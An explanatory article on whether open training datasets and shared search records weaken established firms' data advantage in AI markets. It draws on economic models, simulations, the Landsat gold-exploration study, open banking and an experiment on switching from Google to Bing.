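# Open training datasets and the data advantage of established firms

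## Training data, open datasets and barriers to entry

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning system learns from, such as text for a chatbot, past temperatures and pressures for a weather model, or old queries and clicks for a search engine. Some of it is free online. Much of the rest belongs to companies that gathered it over years of doing business, and many people in business and competition policy think this gives those companies a lasting advantage in AI. An established firm (an incumbent) owns past records that a new competitor (an entrant) can no longer collect.

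Researchers, governments and volunteers have put large bodies of text, images, measurements and scientific results online for free, along with software for cleaning and sorting them. Have these datasets eroded established firms' advantage, and does access to data determine who can enter an AI market? These questions come up in web search, legal research, finance, weather forecasting, biology, chatbots and coding tools.

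### How a model learns from data

A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To set them, training software repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. The result is a file of numbers. Running the model requires that file but not the examples, so a company can share a model while keeping its data private.

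Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model works through a very large body of text, predicting each piece from the pieces before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. Developers measure the text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. Post-training then uses examples, ratings and tasks to shape how the model behaves, for instance by training it to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. One common form of post-training is fine-tuning. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes it as further training on task-specific data that people have usually labelled.

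An entrant may have enough data for fine-tuning but too little for pre-training. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, notes that developers often publish their fine-tuning data but keep their pre-training data private. Token counts also leave out much of what makes data valuable. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) treats the dataset, a curated collection of records, as the main unit that firms trade, and its value depends on quality, format and subject. A firm building a legal tool would pay for a billion tokens of court judgments but not for a billion tokens of repeated advertising.

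### Where a firm gets its data

- Historical proprietary data consists of records that a firm has built up over years and does not share. A supermarket chain's till receipts from the past fifteen years are an example.
- Usage data consists of records of what people do with a product, such as queries, clicks, accepted suggestions and corrections. A phone keyboard produces it whenever someone taps a suggested word.
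- Licensed data belongs to someone else, who allows its use for a fee. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.
- An open dataset is one that anyone may download and train on, whatever the copyright status of what it contains. Wikipedia offers its articles for download in this way.

The labels describe a firm's relation to the data more than the data itself. For example, Reddit posts are historical proprietary data for Reddit and licensed data for Google.

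Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, sorts the inputs to AI in a similar way, though she groups archives and usage records together as a firm's own data. She then separates static holdings from the feedback a product generates once people use it, a distinction that is more useful to a would-be entrant. A rival who obtains a copy of an archive has caught up as of that date, but a copy of usage data starts to go out of date immediately because users keep generating more. Usage data can also create what economists call a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) describes usage data as a by-product of serving customers, which rivals cannot buy or easily replicate, but treats the durability of the advantage as an open empirical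 question.

Firms can also use synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or a simulation. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) relays an argument by the legal scholars Gal and Lynskey that synthetic data can supplement collections otherwise too small to be useful, so a newcomer needs to collect less. However, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that synthetic data can fully replace varied real-world data for rare cases and unfamiliar subjects, where a newcomer's own collection may be thinnest.

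### What "open" means

People call a dataset "open" in at least three senses: anyone can download it, the owners of the material have licensed it for reuse, or its makers have published how they built it. Datasets often meet some of these conditions but not others.

Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, is downloadable, but the pages still belong to whoever wrote them. OpenStreetMap, a map drawn by volunteers, is both downloadable and openly licensed. Openly licensed data, which is either in the public domain or released by its owners under terms allowing reuse, is much scarcer than data that can merely be downloaded. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, says that developers who use only openly licensed data are at a disadvantage because the collections are small. A dataset's licence can also mislead, because the person who assembles a dataset can license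 that work but not other people's articles inside it. Blankvoort warns that many openly licensed datasets still contain copyrighted material.

Developers may lawfully train on some data that they may not lawfully share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as the obvious example, and adds that the public domain differs from country to country. The initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore sorts training data into four legal classes: open, public, obtainable (perhaps for a fee) and unshareable. An entrant could know exactly which medical records a rival's model was trained on and still have to find its own source of such records.

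The main distinction among open models is between open-weight and fully open ones. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, but usually not its training data. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with its training data, code and recipe. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI falls between the two. It requires the parameters, the code, and a description of the data good enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it does not require the release of data that cannot be shared. Volunteers who tested models against the definition found that OLMo met it and Llama 2 did not.

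Open weights give an entrant much of the benefit of another developer's pre-training data without access to the data itself, so the entrant can go straight to post-training on its own examples. It then depends on the original developer's licence and willingness to keep releasing new versions. A fully open model lets the entrant retrain from scratch with a different mix of data, if it can pay for the computing power.

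### Copying, withholding and barriers

Economists call data nonrival because, unlike food, it is not used up when someone uses it. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the example of the records from 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles, which any number of firms could train on at once without leaving less for the others. Privacy aside, it would therefore be efficient for many firms to use the same data.

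Firms often keep their data private even though it is nonrival, meaning that many firms can use it at once. They can encrypt it and monitor who accesses it. Jones and Tonetti observe that the general methods of machine learning are public, while each self-driving car company keeps its driving records private. They explain that a firm may hoard data for fear that a buyer will use it to displace the seller. Data is also hard to trade because a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it makes copying easy. Once a full copy is on the internet, however, its owner has little hope of restricting access again.

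A closed dataset does not necessarily keep competitors out. A barrier to entry keeps out a rival that could otherwise compete, unlike a cost that every firm has to pay. Economists have argued for decades about where to draw that line, and *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces the disagreement to two definitions. In 1956, Joe Bain counted any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. In 1968, George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers must bear and established firms do not.

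If a map company once paid drivers to photograph every street, an entrant would have to spend a huge amount to do the same. The incumbent paid for it too, so under Stigler's definition this is an ordinary cost, while Bain might well call it a barrier. A navigation app that learns traffic speeds from its users' phones gets those records for next to nothing. An entrant without users would have to pay people to drive around to collect them, and both definitions can count that expense as a barrier.

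McAfee and Mialon add two distinctions that suit data well. Some costs only delay entry, but the delay still hurts customers. Some costs, which they call ancillary barriers, would not stop anyone on their own but reinforce other obstacles. A shortage of data could be an ancillary barrier, since a firm might survive the shortage alone but fail if it also had to persuade customers to leave a product they know.

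### The learning curve

How much does a shortage of data hurt? A simple formula describes how a model's error falls as its training data grows:

error = E + B / D^β

D is the amount of data, and E is the error that no amount of data removes. B and β are constants that depend on the task and the method, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The second term, B / D^β, is the avoidable error. It shrinks more and more slowly as D grows, so data has diminishing returns, with each further unit improving the product by less than the one before. With β = 0.3, halving the avoidable error takes ten times the data, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

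In a hypothetical example, an incumbent and a rival both sell software that reads handwritten forms. Some handwriting is illegible to any system, so E, the error that more data can't remove, is 10%. The rival has 1% of the incumbent's data, and the exponent β is 0.3. The rival's avoidable error is then 100^0.3 times the incumbent's, or about four times. The effect on the product depends on how much avoidable error the incumbent has left.

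| Incumbent's avoidable error | Incumbent's total error | Rival's total error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 10.2% | 10.8% |

In both rows the incumbent has a hundred times as much data as the rival. In the first row the rival makes 50% more mistakes, and customers would probably notice. In the second it makes six more mistakes in every thousand forms. The second row could describe an easier task, or the same task after both firms had gathered about two thousand times more data. We can therefore infer very little about the size of an incumbent's advantage just from knowing that it has a hundred times more data than anyone else.

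The value of 0.3 is within the range researchers have measured. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu trained models on slices of datasets, starting from as little as 0.1% and roughly doubling each time. They found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found values near 0.5 for small language models and showed that leaving E out of the formula can make the exponent look less than half its true size. A small rival with 1% of the incumbent's data has 1.4 times the incumbent's avoidable error at β = 0.07 and ten times at β = 0.5, although a higher β also means that avoidable error approaches zero with less data.

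Better methods can make up for missing data. Hestness and colleagues found that improved model designs lowered the whole curve without changing its steepness, which means a smaller B in the formula. In the invented example, a rival that cut B to a quarter of the incumbent's would cancel out the hundredfold shortage, at least until the incumbent copied the method.

The curve has limits as a guide to performance. For language models, the usual version has another term that shrinks as the model gets bigger, so a firm with plenty of data but too little computing power still stops improving. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that this version fits existing training runs well but predicts much larger runs badly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens. The most serious problem for questions of entry is that Hestness and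 colleagues shuffled their data before slicing it, so every slice resembled the whole. An entrant's 1% of the data is rarely a random sample. It may lack the rare queries, the older years or the difficult customers altogether, in which case the formula understates the entrant's handicap.

### When data decides who can enter

Data is the decisive barrier to entry in a market when four conditions hold together:

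1. More of it still improves the product noticeably.
2. No substitute for it exists.
3. Rivals cannot lawfully obtain it.
4. A rival who had it would not still fail for want of computing power, customers or skill.

An older test from business strategy resembles this one. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?*, asked whether a company's data is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and without substitutes, and concluded that it seldom meets all four conditions. A technology industry association funded their work, but the test can be used without accepting their conclusion. One of their examples is the property site Zillow, which built its business on towns' existing property-tax assessments instead of its own customer records.

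A substitute for a dataset can be an open dataset, synthetic data, or an open-weight model already trained on similar material. Even when data has no substitute, an entrant may still be able to buy lawful access to it. If the owner will license it to anyone at a price an entrant can afford, the fee is an ordinary business cost. An exclusive licence shuts out other buyers, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most AI data licences are not exclusive and that buyers pay extra for those that are.

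The last condition is easy to forget, because a firm that fails without data can look as if it failed for lack of data. Vipra and Korinek list data, computing power and talent as separate scarce inputs, and a firm can run out of any of them. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, so a lack of data has not stopped dozens of firms from entering the market. But only eight of them offered the best performance available at their price, and the OECD links the market's concentration to high entry costs, of which data is only one.

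## The argument that past data protects established firms, and the replies

The usual argument for a lasting data advantage starts from the data feedback loop. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, give the example of Grammarly, a program that suggests corrections as people write. The loop has four steps:

1. People write with Grammarly, and the company records which suggestions they accept or correct.
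2. Its engineers use the records to improve later suggestions.
3. The better suggestions attract more writers.
4. Those writers produce more records, and the loop starts again.

A rival with a tenth of the users collects about a tenth of the records each month, so it keeps falling further behind.

This happens only if every step of the loop works. Extra records may stop improving the suggestions, and writers may not notice a small improvement or may use whatever came with their word processor. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) contrasts the loop with an ordinary network effect. A new subscriber immediately makes a phone network more useful to everyone else, while a new Grammarly user helps other users only after the company has learned something from that person's writing.

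### Models of the loop

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in better products. In the model, the more user data a firm has, the less it pays for a given improvement. They found that such a market tips towards monopoly under very mild conditions.

If an improvement would cost the leader $4 million and the follower $6 million, the follower knows that the leader can match anything it does for less money, so it expects to win few users and invests less. It then loses users, and its next improvement costs even more. Once the market has tipped, the follower has almost no reason to invest, and neither does the leader, because no competitor threatens it. Customers get slower improvement and less choice. An earlier version of the paper, *Competing with Big Data* (2017), adds that a dominant firm can extend its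 dominance into a connected market, and from there into others, and that competitors can prevent tipping by sharing their user information.

This result depends on data continuing to lower the cost of quality. Hagiu and Wright's model covers more kinds of learning. A music service can learn from all its listeners which songs go together (across-user learning), and from one listener's history what that person likes (within-user learning). Across-user learning helps the service attract first-time customers. Within-user learning doesn't help with them, but it gives existing listeners a reason to stay. An entrant competing with a service that has only within-user learning could therefore go after first-time customers.

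In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm's lead also depends on the shape of its learning curve, how much data it already has, whether its rival learns as much from the same data, and what customers expect. Expectations can be self-fulfilling because customers who think an entrant will fail stay away, which deprives it of the data it needs.

Hagiu and Wright's articles for business readers are more sceptical. *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* says that in most instances people "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". *Data-enabled learning*, a pair of articles on competition, describes data network effects as usually weaker than ordinary ones and warns that forcing incumbents to share data can leave customers worse off. One possible reason is that firms offer low prices partly to win customers whose data they want, and have less reason to do so if rivals will get the data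 too.

Voluntary sharing can also harm customers. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* models a large general technology firm that enters a small specialist's market, such as smartwatches. The specialist may give the large firm its data for free. Each watch the specialist sells then gives the large firm more data. Because the large firm profits from those sales, it invests less in its own watch and competes less fiercely. Both firms gain, but customers can face higher prices and less innovation.

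Closed data may affect what entrants attempt as well as how many enter. *Why generative AI can make creative destruction more creative but less destructive* (Norbäck and Persson, 2024) models entrepreneurs who have only limited access to an incumbent's operating data. In the model, entry becomes harder, and those who still enter choose riskier projects.

An incumbent's exclusive data can push entrepreneurs toward riskier projects, as an invented example shows. An entrepreneur can choose a safe project with an 80% chance of earning $10 million or a risky one with a 20% chance of earning $35 million. On average, the safe project earns $8 million and the risky one $7 million. The incumbent then improves its product with data the entrepreneur cannot get, which cuts any successful newcomer's earnings by $6 million. The averages fall to $3.2 million for the safe project and $5.8 million for the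 risky one. If entry costs $5 million, only the risky project is still worth starting.

Norbäck and Persson conclude that making incumbents' data available to everyone may not be the best policy, because closed data pushes entrepreneurs towards more original work. They suggest helping entrants get machine-learning tools, for instance through open-source projects. If they are right, counting new firms does not measure the full effect of closed data.

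### Separating data from reputation

An established firm usually has both a familiar name and a lot of data, so it's hard to tell which keeps its customers. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) used a simulation to separate the two effects.

Two firms compete for 2,000 customers who arrive one at a time. For each customer, a firm picks one of ten options, which could be ways of ranking search results. Each option has a fixed chance of satisfying the customer. The firms don't know these chances, and each firm learns only from its own customers. A new customer goes to whichever firm has the better record over its last 100 customers. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 randomly drawn sets of options.

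A greedy firm learns by always picking the option that looks best so far. An exploring firm uses Thompson sampling, which tries uncertain options early and settles on the best one as evidence builds up. Exploring eventually finds better options but disappoints some early customers.

In one set of runs, the incumbent served 200 customers before the entrant arrived, which gave it both data and a reputation. The researchers then removed one of these advantages at a time. In the data-only version, the incumbent kept what it had learned from those customers, but they did not count towards its reputation. In the reputation-only version, they did count, but the incumbent lost what its software had learned from them. The table gives the entrant's share of customers after it arrived, for problems where the options often differ widely in quality. With no head start, two firms using the same method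 would each expect half of the customers.

| Learning methods | Full head start | Data only | Reputation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms explore | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| Incumbent explores, entrant is greedy | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Both firms are greedy | 30% | 33% | 33% |

An incumbent's advantage in either data or reputation is enough on its own to hurt the entrant badly. Data matters more than reputation when the incumbent explores, meaning it tries options it is unsure about, and about as much when it is greedy, meaning it always picks the option that looks best so far. The incumbent has seen 200 customers in both cases, so the difference comes from how much it learned from them. A firm that has shown customers the same thing for years may have a huge archive that is not very informative.

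These results weaken the argument, made by many economists, that diminishing returns to data limit the leader's advantage from the feedback loop. Aridor and colleagues object that such returns describe a firm learning on its own. Under competition, a small lead in quality can bring in most of the next customers and their data. When an exploring firm and a greedy one began competing at the same time, each having already served 20 customers, customers stopped switching between them after only 68 customers on average.

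The outcome is this extreme partly because all the simulated customers go to the firm with the better record, however small the difference, and neither firm can cut its price. When a tenth of customers chose at random instead, the exploring firm, which was the better learner, had a steady enough supply of customers to recover. Its market share was 43% after 2,000 customers and 76% after 10,000, compared with about 30% at both points without the random customers.

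The entrants in these simulations also start with no outside data. In a separate test of firms that started together, the exploring firm's share against a greedy rival rose from 31% to 72% when each firm was given 250 customers instead of 20 before competition began. An open dataset could give a real entrant similar practice if it covers the choices the entrant has to make.

### The case that data entrenches incumbents

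Radsch gives one of the fullest recent versions of this case. She directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. She criticises competition authorities for looking at one dataset in one market, while a company like Google combines its own records, licensed data, public web pages and synthetic data across many markets. Each kind makes the others more useful.

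Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each. People upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and Google can train on it while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms. Google can also afford to license data. After it made a deal with Reddit, it was for a time the only search engine that Reddit didn't block. Google then puts its models into products that people already use, and their reactions provide new training data. A rival that downloaded the same web pages as Google would still lack the videos, the licensed data and the users' reactions.

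Size also makes legal risk easier to bear. Google and Microsoft have promised to cover business customers who face copyright claims from using the two firms' AI products. Radsch points out that a small developer can't make that promise, so cautious customers choose the large firms, which then collect the usage data.

She concedes that exclusive licences are very rare, and that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while that remains true. But she argues that firms can get much of the effect of exclusivity by other means. For example, a publisher that accepts cloud credits and software from an AI company as part of a deal may find it expensive to work with a competitor later.

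Radsch describes plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure them. Unless we can estimate how much worse Google's models would be without its search records or YouTube, we can't tell whether the layers add up to a barrier or to a modest advantage that Google would have anyway because of its money and engineers.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, also expect the market for large general-purpose models to become concentrated. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep new firms out for long, but they worry about who controls complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention. These include computing power, non-public data, safety expertise and the data that users generate. They expect most new firms to build applications on incumbents' models, much as app makers do on smartphones. They could be right even if data contributes much less than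 computing power.

### The case against

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar 2026) argues that access to data is not currently a barrier to entry in generative AI. Abbott and Marar work at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets. They treat the price of data as a capital cost, like the price of a factory. In their view, that cost becomes a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would.

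Another objection comes from *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024). Incumbents use data to make products better or cheaper. If that counts as a barrier, then so does any improvement by an incumbent, and so does competition itself. This objection is stronger when a firm earned its data by having the better product than when it got its users in some other way. For example, a US judge has ruled that Google unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, notably through agreements that made it the default search engine. Those agreements also brought it queries.

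Abbott and Marar's evidence is mostly about market entry. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 17 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Some were large technology companies, but start-ups such as Anthropic had also raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and could buy, license or download the data they needed. Abbott and Marar also argue that having the right data often matters more than having the most. They expect a face-recognition system for a diverse city to work better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one race or sex.

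Manne and Auer offer older examples. Google overtook Yahoo with far fewer users and far less data. TikTok grew despite Instagram's much larger user base, and Uber had no customer records when it challenged taxi companies that had them. These examples show that entrants can overcome a data advantage, but they include only firms that succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the entrants that gave up because they lacked data, so we don't know how typical these successes are.

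In a shorter article, *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, Abbott (2026) says that people confuse valuable data with indispensable data. Instead of collecting a huge dataset, a developer might connect a model to a customer's own documents or fine-tune an open-weight model. He also cites the narrowing performance gap between open and closed models, but that gap could be narrowing for reasons unrelated to data, such as cheaper computing or better methods.

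His most useful point is that data for one job may be worthless for another. Records that improve a consumer search engine may do nothing for a legal research tool. If so, one has to ask separately for each market whether data is a barrier to entry.

### Google's record as evidence

Both sides have used Google's performance in generative AI as evidence. Manne and Auer argued in February 2024 that if data gave incumbents a large advantage, Google, Meta and Amazon should have led the new market. Instead, a start-up's chatbot, ChatGPT, led with an estimated 60% of the market. In April 2023 it had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. Meta had been working on chatbots for years and perhaps had the world's largest collection of real conversations.

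The description was accurate, but Google did not stay behind. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of its index on October 28, 2026, when only selected users had access to it (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November it ranked a later Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Google caught up in quality sooner than in use. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use and Gemini had 14.6%, according to figures that Abbott and Marar cite.

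Manne and Auer did call the market unsettled, and they thought OpenAI's strongest competition might come from the big platforms. They also conceded that the platforms' existing services could become an advantage later.

Google's data might explain its recovery, but so might its great wealth, its own AI chips, its experienced researchers, or the products through which it could put Gemini in front of billions of people. OpenAI's early lead is equally unclear evidence about the value of private data. OpenAI trained its early models largely on public text, without needing search logs or private messages, but it also had billions of dollars from Microsoft. Google may also have made little use of its private records at first, in which case we can't judge their value from its slow start.

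The November ranking shows that a firm can reach the front without starting with a search engine or a social network, since OpenAI and Anthropic both did, but it doesn't show how much those assets helped Google. OpenAI is also now an incumbent itself, with hundreds of millions of users. Its early success is evidence about how well the data other companies held in 2022 protected them, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's own usage data will now protect it from newcomers.

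### Replies that help both sides

Synthetic data might spare entrants from collecting records. Abbott and Marar cite researchers who trained an image-recognition system entirely on artificial pictures and got better results than with the corresponding real ones. Abbott and Marar acknowledge that synthetic data inherits flaws from the data used to generate it, and that models can deteriorate if developers rely on synthetic data too much.

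Radsch doubts that synthetic data will help entrants much. A model that can produce good synthetic data has usually learned from large amounts of real data, so the firms with the best real data can also make the best synthetic data. In the image example, the generator that made the artificial pictures had learned from real ones. An entrant may be able to use someone else's generator, but only if the owner allows it.

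Whether synthetic data can offset an incumbent's data advantage probably depends on what the data imitates. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* distinguishes data made by altering real records, data that fills gaps in a real collection, and data simulated almost entirely from background knowledge. A simulation of a board game or a falling object can be reliable with little or no collected data because everyone knows the rules, so an entrant can run it as well as an incumbent can. There are no such rules for what people will click on or which suggestions they will reject. An entrant that invents records of this behavior is guessing, without an incumbent's ability to check the guesses against real customers.

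Methods that need less data raise a similar problem. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, describe two effects. The access effect is that a firm needs less data to reach a given level of performance, which helps newcomers. The performance effect is that every firm, including the incumbent, gets better results from the data it already has.

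The incumbent may then earn more from its improvement. If a better recommendation system makes people use a service 5% more, a service with 100 million users gains far more than one with 100,000. Small improvements can also be very valuable when a system is already highly reliable. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. A self-driving car may be impossible to sell until it reaches some level of reliability, and a new method could get only the firm with the most data to that level.

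Tucker and colleagues model better methods in two ways, and the choice makes a big difference to entrants. A method might multiply the value of all the data a firm has. Or it might act like adding the same amount of data to every firm's collection, which is also roughly what an open dataset does. Take an incumbent with 100 units of data and an entrant with 1, on the learning curve from the previous section with β = 0.3:

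| | Incumbent's avoidable error | Entrant's avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 8% |
| A new method makes all data ten times as useful | 1% | 4% |
| An open dataset gives each firm another 100 units | 1.6% | 2% |

The new method helps both firms, but the entrant still makes four times as many avoidable errors as the incumbent. The open dataset nearly closes this gap. That result assumes the open data is as useful for the task as the incumbent's own data, which is often untrue. A firm with a million public web pages and no customer records may know little about what its customers want.

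### What happened when data became public

Gold exploration offers better evidence on market entry than the history of chatbots, because the timing of public data releases had little to do with the firms. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj 2022) studies the effect of Landsat, a US satellite programme that began photographing the Earth in 1972. Its images helped geologists look for promising rock formations without first surveying a region from the ground or the air.

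Technical failures and cloud cover delayed usable Landsat images of some regions by years. These delays had little to do with where gold was or which companies were looking for it, so Nagaraj could compare how discoveries changed after a region got usable images with how they changed over the same years in regions that did not have them yet.

The images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries, and new entrants' share of the market rose from about 10% to 25%. These figures imply that entrants' discoveries rose almost fivefold, while established companies' discoveries rose by more than half. The images were worth more to firms that couldn't have afforded their own surveys, even though established companies could use the same images and had more money to act on them. The last row of the table shows this pattern, in which everyone receives the same data and it helps those with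 the least more than anyone else.

Landsat is good evidence about archives, but it had no feedback loop, because a company that found gold did not get better satellite images as a result. The company also didn't need to persuade customers to leave a rival, and it still had to pay for drilling.

Banking resembles the loop more closely, because banks collect new records every day. Under open banking, customers can tell their bank to share their transaction records with another company. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina and colleagues, 2025) counts 49 countries with such policies and finds that investment in new financial technology firms rose after governments adopted them. In Britain, small businesses used open banking to start borrowing from new lenders. The evidence is weaker than Nagaraj's, since a government may adopt open banking because its country's financial start-ups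 are already growing. The paper's model also predicts higher prices for some borrowers, including people who prefer to keep their records private.

Open banking lets customers take their own history to another firm, which addresses the within-user learning that Hagiu and Wright describe. It does less about across-user learning, because no individual can give a new search engine the pooled queries and clicks of millions of other people.

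## Google's search records and the orders to share them

A US court and the European Commission have both ordered Google to share records of its users' queries and clicks with competitors. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that the Commission puts Google's share of web searches worldwide at about 90% and Microsoft Bing's at about 5%. The court and the Commission both assume that Google's records of past searches help it maintain that lead. Economists have estimated how much those records would help Bing and found a small effect.

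### What a search engine learns from its users

Click-and-query data is a search engine's record of what people typed, which results the engine showed and in what order, and which ones they clicked. It may also include how long they stayed on a page before returning to the results, and their language, device and rough location.

Suppose a thousand people search for "boiler losing pressure", and most skip the first result, click the third and don't return to the results. This suggests that the third page answers the question better, so the search engine can move it to the top. If people then click it but return within seconds, the engine can move it down again.

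The same records have other uses. When many people type one query, click nothing and then type a similar one, the second is probably a good suggestion for the next person who types the first. "Jaguar" may mean the animal or the car, and clicks show which one people usually want. The records also contain the addresses of pages that people visit, which a rival could use to find pages missing from its own index, the stored copy of the web that an engine searches. According to PPC Land, the Commission included all these uses among its reasons for making Google share the records.

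Small search engines are at the greatest disadvantage on rare queries. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, examined a year of Bing searches and found that more than 38% were for queries entered fewer than 100 times. If Google receives a query 50 times a year, an engine with 1% of Google's traffic receives it about once every two years. Google has long argued that extra data soon stops helping. That is plausible for common, easy queries such as "facebook.com", but less so for a query an engine has received only twice.

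No open dataset can replace Google's search records. Common Crawl gives an entrant web pages to search, but not records of what people looked for or which pages satisfied them. Only a company with many search users can collect those records, and they soon go out of date as new events and new wording appear. The Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), describes them as data that "only Google Search can collect at scale".

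Search records are also dangerous to publish. In 2006 the internet company AOL released a search log that replaced each user's name with a code. Because the code linked all of a person's searches, readers could sometimes work out who had made them. One user, for example, had looked up a family name, a particular housing estate and a gardening business in the area, which together narrowed down who the person was. A log without such links is safer but less useful for learning how people rephrase a failed search.

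### Why people stay with Google

A rival search engine can fail because its results are worse or because people never try it. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to distinguish between these explanations. In the spring of 2024, they recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States from an online survey panel. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. After excluding people who searched very little, had no consistent search engine or left the study early, they analysed the remaining 1,461. About 96% of these used Google.

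The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | Bing got 1% of searches |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default engine and helped them set it | 1.2% picked Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | 33% of those who switched for $10 chose to stay with Bing |
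| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 46% of those who switched were still using Bing after two months |

Few people switched to Bing when asked to choose a search engine, so the effort of changing a setting can't be what keeps most of them with Google. Many more switched when they were paid to try Bing. Of the people offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept using Bing after the payments ended. In a later survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

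Of the few Bing users in the sample, 14% moved to Google when the researchers asked them to choose, and paying Bing users to use Google for two weeks did not raise that share. They apparently already knew what Google was like, whereas Google users had a low opinion of Bing, which most of them rarely used.

Of the people in the default-change group who kept Bing, 38% said they wanted it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found switching too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine.

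They used these results to build a model of the US desktop market and simulate changes to it. The last column below is the estimated gain or loss to users, converted to dollars.

| Simulated change | Bing's share | Effect per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – |
| Everyone pays attention, knows both engines and can switch for free | 24% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users see a choice screen | 12% | +$0.07 |
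| Bing is the default in every browser | 50% | –$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 26% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its click-and-query data | 11% | +$0.01 |

Bing's share would more than double without these frictions, but Google would keep about three-quarters of the market. Most people in the experiment preferred Google, and some would not leave it even for $25. Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most people to it, but many of them would dislike it and stay anyway. Letting people try Bing before they choose would win it slightly more users than removing all these frictions, without keeping people on an engine they dislike.

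The simulations cover only desktop searches. The sample was also younger and better educated than the average US adult, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10.

### How much Google's data would improve Bing

The last row of the table depends on an estimate from Bing's internal logs. Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen in the previous year and tracked them for the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which someone clicks the top result.

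The researchers compared each query with itself as searches accumulated, rather than comparing common queries with rare ones, because common queries are often easier. The people searching can also change over time. Those who look up a news story on the first day may want to read about it, while later searchers may only be checking a date and have no need to click. To remove this effect, the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from which page Bing ranked first.

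They found that more data helps, with diminishing returns. The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches. Each doubling added about half a percentage point, for a total rise of 6.1 points from a query's first search to its 5,000th. With Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks on the top result per thousand searches.

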